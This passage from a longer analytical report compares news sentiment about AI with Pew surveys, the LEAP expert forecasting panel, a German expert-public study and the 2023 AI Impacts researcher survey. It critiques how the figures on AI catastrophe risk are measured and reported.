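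The technology press has a similar bias. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* examines ten technology sites. TechCrunch, which reports heavily on start-ups and their funding, was one of the most positive, while Gizmodo was more negative than positive. Coverage in the quality press may be even more critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023 found a more critical approach than people had assumed.

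Search terms can also leave out the most relevant articles. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used only articles that contained the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". This keeps the subject constant over the years, but it misses articles that refer only to ChatGPT or generative AI, which became common just when public concern rose. Paluch also excluded opinion pieces, where writers are most likely to state a view. The final corpus had 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, and nearly half the articles came from right-leaning outlets.

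In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) of the University of Málaga argued that positive and negative are the wrong categories. They instead measured how far headlines present AI as a mysterious being that acts on its own, which they call "AI anxiety". Their sample was 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. They recorded nine features of each headline, including whether AI performed the action, whether its verb was one normally used for humans, whether the headline asked a question or referred to the future, and whether it mentioned a danger such as AI escaping control. They used principal component analysis to reduce the nine features to three components, added these up, and put the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

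The index rose by 10.6% after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. Much of the regional rise probably came from a change in how many headlines each newspaper supplied. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper with the lowest anxiety score of all ten, supplied 79 headlines before ChatGPT, about three quarters of the regional total. Afterwards it supplied only about a third, because the other regional papers had hardly covered AI before and now did so often. This shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper's tone had changed. Scores at four of the five regional papers rose by between 16% and 59%, less than the group's 61.4%.

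The nine features are also only loosely related. Their internal reliability, which measures how far they reflect a single underlying quality, was 0.587, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The index may be measuring several habits of headline writers, some of which have little to do with anxiety. For example, headline writers often use question marks just to get clicks.

### Agreement in level

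None of the studies that report a balance of positive and negative coverage found a balance like the one in Pew's surveys.

| Measure | Positive or more excited | Neutral or equal | Negative or more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues, articles, 2018–2023 | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| *Fear of Artificial Intelligence*, headlines scored with FLAIR, 2020–2024 | 60% | no such category | 40% |
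| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, headlines, 2024–2025 | 18% | 77% | 5% |
| Pew, August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| Pew, June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |

The last headline study and the June 2025 survey are the closest in time. In the study, positive headlines outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one, while in the survey, people who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited by five to one.

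The middle columns measure different things. A neutral headline usually reports something without emotion, while a person who is equally concerned and excited may feel strongly both ways. Without those columns, the headlines and the survey responses differ even more plainly on which feeling is more common. Even among the Rutgers headlines, which the researchers consider alarmingly negative, FLAIR rated three positive for every two negative.

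A skewed corpus probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To match the 2025 poll, the corpus would need about five negative headlines for every positive one, and none of the outlet groups described here comes close. The difference between tone and stance probably explains more of the gap. Much of the coverage is about product launches, funding rounds and share prices, which reporters describe in upbeat or businesslike language. Xian and colleagues found that articles about business and companies' technology had the most positive tone and that articles about regulation and security were neutral to negative.

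Pew found much more excitement about AI among experts than among the public. The level of news tone might be closer to expert opinion, but the software that scores tone was trained on tweets, so its zero point is unlikely to match a neutral opinion of AI.

### Agreement in change

News tone could still track changes in opinion, the main one being the jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023.

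Paluch's long-run trend is consistent with rising concern. Tone, as scored by a word-list program called LIWC, became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year between 2018 and 2024. The decline was statistically clear and about the same in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, but it was tiny. If people's feelings about AI followed a bell curve, a rise in concern from 38% to 52% would be a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations in eight months, more than ten times the yearly shift in tone. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on the spread of articles and the other on the spread of people. Paluch also fitted a straight line to the seven years, which would smooth out a sudden change.

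By contrast, Paluch counted words for hopeful and threatening expectations about the future and found that the balance became slightly more hopeful, mainly because of centrist outlets. A researcher who used this index as a proxy for public opinion would have concluded that Americans were becoming more optimistic.

Paluch also looked for a break at ChatGPT's release by comparing the trend in tone over the 30 days before it with the trend over the 30 days after. There was no statistically significant change, but this is weak evidence that nothing happened because the estimate was so imprecise. By the end of the month, the tone could have been anywhere from 1.3 standard deviations below the earlier trend to 0.4 above it. The window also ended on 30 December 2022, before most of the rise in concern. The average across outlets also masked some real changes, since the trend in tone turned upwards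 in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards in right-leaning ones.

Headlines from the ten newspapers in the Málaga study fit the poll better. After ChatGPT's release, positive sentiment in them fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%, although positive headlines remained more common. Only two of the newspapers were American. The San Francisco Chronicle's score on the anxiety index rose by half, while the New York Times's score fell.

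Tone on the technology sites matched public concern least well. In January 2023 the positive and negative portions of their articles were about equal. By April the coverage was mostly positive, while public concern was rising fastest. In April 2024 the average article was 67% positive, and in July 2024 it was more than half negative. In Pew's next survey, in August 2024, concern was at 51%, one point lower than the year before. If the public had been responding to the tone of these sites, concern in the summer of 2024 should have been very different from concern in the summer of 2023.

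The evidence that changes in news tone track changes in public concern is therefore mixed. One study of newspapers shows a clear negative turn at about the time concern rose. Another shows a drift far too slow to match that rise, and the tone of the technology press shifted in a positive direction. From these scores alone, no one in 2023 could have told that the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI had risen by more than a third.

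### Volume instead of tone

The amount of coverage changed much more than its tone. The Google News collection in *Fear of Artificial Intelligence* contains 11,208 headlines for 2021, 13,952 for 2022 and 34,527 for 2023. The ten newspapers in the Málaga study published 273 headlines about AI in the six months before ChatGPT and 1,409 in the six months after. The ten technology sites published about 155 articles a month from 2016 to November 2022 and about 430 a month from then until July 2024.

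More coverage could make people more concerned even if its tone stayed the same. If 10.7% of the Google News headlines were frightening in every year, as in the sample that people labelled, the collection would contain about four frightening headlines a day in 2022 and ten a day in 2023. The number of reassuring headlines would grow by the same factor, but if people notice and remember threats more than product news, as the Rutgers researchers assume, they could still become more concerned overall. The subject may also have been new to many people, who would have had no reason to worry about AI in daily life before they had thought about it.

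Volume also fits the small change between 2021 and 2022, when the number of headlines grew by about a quarter and concern rose by one point. It fits less well after 2023. In the first weeks of 2024 the Google News collection grew by about 120 headlines a day, up from 95 in 2023, and the technology sites published more in May 2024 than in any other month, but concern did not change. Volume also doesn't explain why concern among adults under 30 rose by eight points between August 2024 and June 2025. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, coverage peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, then gradually declined.

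The idea could still hold if heavy coverage introduces people to a subject once and has little effect afterwards. This is plausible, but the hypothesis was made to fit the same data, so testing it would require another case.

The polling and news data are both very limited. Pew's series has six readings, and only one of the five year-to-year changes is large. With six pairs of values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual statistical test, which assumes that each reading is independent of the last. That assumption is doubtful for public opinion. The Google News collection covers only three complete years. Almost anything that jumped in early 2023 and stayed high would match the polls about as well. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, so people may have become concerned after trying it or hearing about it from their children or colleagues.

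The timing of the coverage also doesn't fully match the rise in concern. Pew carried out its 2023 survey at the beginning of August, but the Google News count for that year peaked in October, so some of the coverage that seems to explain the rise appeared after people had answered. Yearly polls can't show whether concern rose with the first wave of ChatGPT stories or in May, when, according to Xian and colleagues, coverage of regulation and security surged in the week after the White House met technology executives. Monthly polling through the first half of 2023 would have shown this.

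Article volume is probably the better guide to the 2023 jump in concern, since it at least changed by a comparable amount at roughly the same time. But this judgment is based on one event, so it would not justify using article counts to estimate next year's level of concern.

### A check across countries

Countries offer more cases than years do. If news tone reflects belief, the public should be more concerned where coverage is more negative.

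Poushter and colleagues surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025. Across all 25 countries, including the United States, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Excited people outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea.

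For *Hype, hope or harm*, the media-monitoring company CARMA scored 12,000 articles from the same year, published by 500 outlets in 37 markets, and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. The coverage was 57% positive, and in most of the surveyed markets it overstated how excited the public was, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. The mismatch in level between news tone and public opinion is therefore not unique to the United States.

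Regional differences in coverage only partly match differences in opinion. The table compares CARMA's estimate of how much coverage presents AI as transforming the economy and society, rather than changing them gradually, with medians calculated from Pew's country figures.

| Region | Coverage presenting AI as transformational | Median share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Americas (5 countries in Pew's survey) | about two thirds | 45% |
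| Europe (10) | about half | 36% |
| Asia (4) | about two thirds | 24% |
| Middle East (2) | about two thirds | 24% |

Europe has more cautious coverage and a more worried public than Asia or the Middle East, as one would expect if tone reflected belief. The Americas are an exception, with bold coverage and the most worried public. This measure does not quite capture optimism, because a transformation can be frightening as well as exciting. CARMA's figures on risk are more relevant, but they cover fewer regions. Nearly 60% of European coverage portrayed the risks of AI as medium or high, compared with about 40% in Africa and the Middle East, where Pew also found less concern.

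The subjects of coverage give a similar result. In Xian and colleagues' corpus, the largest topic in India was companies' technical development (38% of articles), and in Canada it was regulation and security (35%). Pew found that 19% of Indians and 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI. Coverage and opinion agree in these two countries but not in the United States, where the largest topic was business even though Americans were more concerned than Canadians. The press-release services in the American part of the corpus may partly explain this.

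Surveys of the same country can also give conflicting results. CARMA's survey put Brazil among the most pro-AI publics in the world. Pew, which interviewed Brazilians face to face, found that 48% were mainly concerned and only 10% mainly excited, among the most negative results in any country. CARMA classed Japan as an anxious market, but only 28% of Japanese respondents in Pew's survey were mainly concerned. CARMA averaged about 330 respondents per market, for a margin of error of at least five points, but sampling error alone could not explain these differences. The surveys probably differed in their questions and in how they found respondents. A researcher comparing Brazilian news tone with public opinion would find that it matched one survey but not the other.

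Even within one survey, whether media coverage seems more negative or more positive than public opinion can depend on the question. In Saudi Arabia, which Pew did not include, CARMA found that the public was 14 percentage points more excited about AI, and 10 points less trusting of it, than the country's media coverage suggested.

How much people have heard about AI is a rough proxy for the volume of coverage in their country. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the share who had heard a lot correlates weakly (about 0.36) with the share who were mainly concerned, and with so few countries this could be chance. Japan, France and Germany had the largest shares who had heard a lot, and none of them was among the most concerned. Within countries the relationship is often reversed. In *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), a chapter of the same Pew report, 39% of South Koreans who had heard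 a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. People who follow AI closely may do so because they already like it, and they are more often young and well educated, so this doesn't show that news coverage makes anyone more enthusiastic. But it does make it less likely that more coverage simply produces more concern.

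## The same questions put to experts and the public

News coverage of AI has so far looked much more positive than American public opinion, but it might still reflect the views of people who work on AI. To find out, researchers have to ask experts and the public the same questions at about the same time. Pew did this in 2024, and a forecasting panel has done it regularly since 2025. A German team also compared the two groups' views of 71 imagined futures.

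### Pew's paired survey

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compared two Pew surveys. The public survey, of 5,410 people in August 2024, supplied that year's figures in Pew's yearly series on concern about AI.

For the expert survey, the researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024. They searched for the email addresses of those who lived in the United States, and 1,013 people answered between 14 August and 31 October 2024. Respondents had to confirm that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts could include people who study the social effects of AI as well as people who build language models. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so they represent only those who replied.

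| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of AI on the US over the next 20 years** | | |
| Positive | 56% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |
| **Feelings about more AI in daily life** | | |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
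| **Effect of AI on them personally** | | |
| More likely to benefit them | 76% | 24% |
| More likely to harm them | 15% | 43% |

Men were more positive than women in both surveys. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. These figures and the overall 56% imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of experts would have been positive, still almost three times the public's share. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general population (22%).

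Commercial interest doesn't explain much of the gap either, since 55% of the experts at universities expected a positive effect, compared with 63% of those at private companies. Experience with AI may explain more. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, but only a third of the public had. Among people who had used one, though, 61% of experts and only 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful, so familiarity alone would probably not close the gap. People who already like AI are presumably also more likely to work in the field.

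The two groups agreed on regulation. Most experts (56%) and about six in ten adults were more worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of adults) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%). Few in either group thought AI would be good for elections or the news, and about equal shares of each were highly concerned about some specific risks, including bias.

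Similar shares of experts (57%) and adults (55%) also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But adults were more often unsure (26%, compared with 4% of experts) and less often comfortable with the control they had (19%, compared with 38% of experts).

People can therefore be enthusiastic about AI and still want stricter rules for it. An index that correctly scored experts' language as positive would be a poor guide to their views on regulation.

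### Why one tone score can't match both groups

Pew's results set a limit on what any tone score can do. Subtract the share who are more concerned from the share who are more excited, and the balance is +32 for experts and −40 for the public, a difference of 72 points. Suppose that someone could measure the tone of the news on exactly this scale and call the result T. Then

|T − 32| + |T + 40| ≥ 72,

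so the score must be at least 36 points away from one of the groups. A score of −4 would be equally far from both and would describe neither. Better software or a better choice of articles can't remove this limit, so anyone who uses news tone to estimate the level of opinion has to specify whose opinion they mean.

In the tone studies from the previous section, positive minus negative is +22 for the articles that Xian and colleagues collected and +13 for the headlines in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*. At face value, both scores are within 20 points of the experts and more than 50 points from the public. But the scores depend heavily on how much text the software classifies as neutral. Even an exact match with the experts would not show that reporters were conveying expert opinion, because many positive product stories could produce the same score.

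A single media sentiment index cannot match the average opinion of both experts and the public if the two differ, but it could still track changes in both if they rose and fell together. Testing that requires repeated surveys of both groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of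 the public.

The researchers weight the experts' answers so that each of the four fields counts equally. They also adjust for ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. If people with such ties were more willing to take part, the unadjusted panel could look more worried than the experts it is meant to represent.

Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew asks for opinions about the next 20 years but does not define outcomes that anyone could later check. LEAP's questions mostly do, and some of the panel's pay depends on accuracy. A standard way to reward accuracy is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that the true probability is q expects a penalty of

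q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. Panelists therefore do best by reporting what they really believe. This probably matters less for questions about 2050, since nobody can score the answers for decades.

Because LEAP goes back to the same people, it can also measure change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. These changes are small, and they concern AI's importance, not whether it will be good or bad. Still, they suggest that expert and public beliefs about AI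 do not always change together.

### The odds of an AI disaster

LEAP's ninth wave, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

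The 62% is a median probability, so about half of the experts put the probability at 62% or higher. It is not the share of experts who expect such an event. The event would not have to threaten humanity. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed no one would count, as would an accident about as deadly as the crash of a small airliner. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

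Panelists also estimated the probability of a far worse outcome, a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population that would be more than 800 million deaths. They answered separately for a world with slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and for one with rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were:

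| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a tiny starting point. With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, so experts thought AI would be the main danger.

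Other expert groups have given different odds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds meant to refine a group's judgments. A summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030, which could include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all by 2050, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

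The risks in the Delphi study are surely not independent, and its definition of catastrophe also included "other harms", so the disagreement is smaller than these figures suggest. But a reporter could still write that experts consider an AI catastrophe by 2030 likely, or that they consider it unlikely, and cite a survey either way.

Superforecasters gave the highest odds in LEAP's question about the smaller event, but they haven't always been more worried than experts. In a 2022 tournament, experts on average gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and superforecasters gave 1%, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Someone could easily think that a deadly accident is likely and that extinction is very unlikely. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*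 found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress don't give an overall probability of catastrophe, because that also depends on how likely each kind of progress is. The panel answered a different question in LEAP's first release, in November 2025, although Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as if they were these probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

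titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. An answer to that question is a prediction about a vote. Suppose, using numbers from titotal's article, that an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

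0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

This expert should answer 36%, although they think the probability is 23%. Someone who answers 23% may believe rapid progress is much less likely than that.

We don't know how many panelists noticed the difference. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal concluded that the result is hard to interpret, since some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted the vote.

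The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and no longer presents 23% as the probability of rapid progress. The researchers defended the question by arguing that they can check a predicted vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. They also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. This is reasonable, as the error concerned one question out of 18, and titotal did not claim that it undermined the rest. But the question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so it was an obvious one for journalists to pick out. A newspaper that quoted the first release word for word would have misreported what the experts had been asked.

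A commenter on titotal's article raised another problem, which the correction does not solve. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose.

### The German comparison

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person saw 15 of them, chosen at random, and rated each for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, meaning how good or bad it would be if the statement came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

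| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts expected more from AI than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in it. All four differences were statistically clear. The average ratings are less informative than the differences between the groups, because they depend on which statements the researchers chose. Replacing ten of the grim statements with ten about medicine would probably have raised both groups' value ratings, just as the choice of articles can raise a media tone score.

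Experts and the public differed much less in how they ranked the 71 statements than in how high their ratings were. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value, so the developments that experts rated more favorably were mostly the ones that the public did too. A proxy could in principle rank developments much as both groups do, but it can't match the level of both groups' ratings.

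On average, the public expected less from AI than experts did, but it considered some of the most frightening outcomes more likely. The public rated the likelihood that humans can no longer control AI at +18, while experts rated it at −24. For AI destroying humanity, the ratings were −20 from the public and −76 from experts. The two groups considered AI dividing society almost equally likely, with ratings of +42 from the public and +44 from experts.

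Some of these gaps may be due to careless answers. The public gave the destruction of humanity a value of only −43, compared with −81 among experts. (The researchers write that the public felt more negatively about it, but their table shows the opposite.) Few people can think that the end of humanity would be only moderately bad, so some respondents probably answered without much thought. Random answers pull an average towards zero, which would make an unlikely disaster look more likely. But they could not turn a negative average into +18, so the difference over control of AI is more convincing.

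The expert ratings are also less precise than a sample of 119 suggests, because each expert rated only 15 statements, leaving about 25 ratings per statement. The researchers recruited participants through recent publications, conferences and their own contacts, and most of the experts worked in Germany.

### More worried, but with lower odds

In Pew's survey, the public was more than three times as likely as experts to be mainly concerned about AI, but in LEAP, the public gave a deadly or very costly AI event little more than half the probability that experts did. These findings are compatible because people can worry about AI without thinking that a particular disaster is likely.

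One reason is that the public expects AI to be less capable. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. People who expect weaker AI should also expect it to cause fewer cyberattacks and infrastructure failures. But they will expect fewer benefits too, and may dislike what AI is already doing to their work or relationships.

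Experts expect both large harms and large benefits. In LEAP's tenth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Superforecasters gave the highest probability of an AI-driven disaster (70%), yet they were also the group most likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years (69.8%, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public). A tone index would probably count an article about their disaster forecast as negative, even though most of them were optimistic about AI.

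People also differ in how much a given risk matters to them. In the German study, perceived benefit influenced experts' overall judgment of AI about three times as much as perceived risk did, but only about twice as much among the public. Members of the public could therefore see the same risk as experts but be more put off by it.

The wording of the question also matters. When Pew asked whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, 35% of adults and 20% of experts thought this was extremely or very likely, so here the public was more pessimistic. Pew did not define major harm, and respondents could have been thinking of lost jobs or loneliness. Experts may have found it easier to imagine LEAP's event happening because it had a definite threshold. The match between Pew's 35%, which is a share of people, and LEAP's 35%, which is a median probability, is a coincidence.

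Many people find it hard to put a number on a rare event. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The public's 35% estimate in LEAP is for a much more likely event, but it could also depend on the answer format.

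Finally, Pew and LEAP drew their public samples very differently. Pew recruits people by post from a random sample of home addresses. LEAP invited people who had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier online studies, then weighted them to match the population on traits such as age, education and party. This weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting, or for what people learn by answering questions about AI every month.

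Pew and LEAP both asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Almost the same share of experts expected a positive effect in each survey, 56% in Pew's and 57.5% in LEAP's, but the public's share was 17% in Pew's and 42% in LEAP's. The surveys were almost two years apart, but Pew's yearly question shows no sign that Americans became more enthusiastic in that time. LEAP's public is therefore probably much less worried about AI than Americans in general, and a random sample might not give the same 35%. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same random sample both Pew's question about concern and LEAP's question about disaster.

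## The 2023 survey of AI researchers and its headlines

News reports about what AI experts fear often draw on a series of surveys older than LEAP. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results, from 2024, and sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers therefore seem to have brought their forecasts forward again. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047.

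In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another new survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys' questions are too different to show a trend, but the results suggest that the 2023 figures may no longer describe the field.

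The 2023 survey is still the largest in the AI Impacts series, and it produced the widely repeated headline that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

### Who answered

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five large AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The survey closed on 24 October 2023 with 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. The press reported on a first version of the paper in January 2024, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in October 2025.

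The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. In a small pilot, one group was offered $50 and another nothing. The group offered $50 replied much more often, so the researchers offered it to everyone.

The survey's 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that would predict about 10% for a mailing of this size. But one reader of Grace's forum post on the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

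The researchers checked for this kind of bias by comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. However, industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, and women were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond. Those who had studied there gave a higher median than the rest, so including more of them would have made the results more alarming.

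Grace makes a stronger argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). If people motivated by fear of AI had produced the 5% median, leaving them out should lower it, but the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

This makes a large bias unlikely, but a moderate one could still have changed the headline. On the survey's broadest question about very bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%, because

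0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%.

A gap of that size is easy to imagine. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%. The true median might therefore be 2% or 3%, which would contradict the headline but not the finding that many researchers take the risk seriously.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, they had to assume that there would at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

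For the second question, the survey software randomly gave each person one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third was the first with a 100-year limit added.

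| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

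None of the four questions was about extinction alone. AI Impacts included disempowerment because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity. But a researcher who thinks humans will survive under the permanent rule of machines, or of a dictator who owns the machines, could have given a high probability without expecting anyone to die. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, and that describing the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

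The median probability of a catastrophe was 10% when the question asked about losing control of AI and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. The first should be no higher than the second, because losing control is only one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe. But the medians exaggerate a small difference in the answers, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in the first version and 47% did in the second. People presumably prefer round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%. The difference of four points could easily be chance.

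The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in October 2023, although answers to the more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. Between those two surveys, news coverage of AI multiplied and Americans' concern about AI rose sharply. Researchers' beliefs about these risks therefore did not follow the rise in either news coverage or public concern.

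### Mean, median and share

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe, in percent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80.

The researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the mean is 16.4%, and 40% of them give at least 10%. These figures resemble the real answers about AI advances. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the chance at one in twenty, that the average estimate is about one in six, or that four in ten researchers put it at one in ten or higher.

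The three figures respond to different changes. If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean falls to 10.4% and the other two stay the same. If the researcher who answered 10% answers 9% instead, the share falls from 40% to 30% and the mean barely changes.

The best figure depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical researcher well, and a few extreme answers can't distort it. The mean is the better choice for someone who needs a single estimate and thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right. The share is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know whether only a small group is worried, as long as it is reported with its threshold.

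All three leave out researchers' hopes. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

### From the paper to the news

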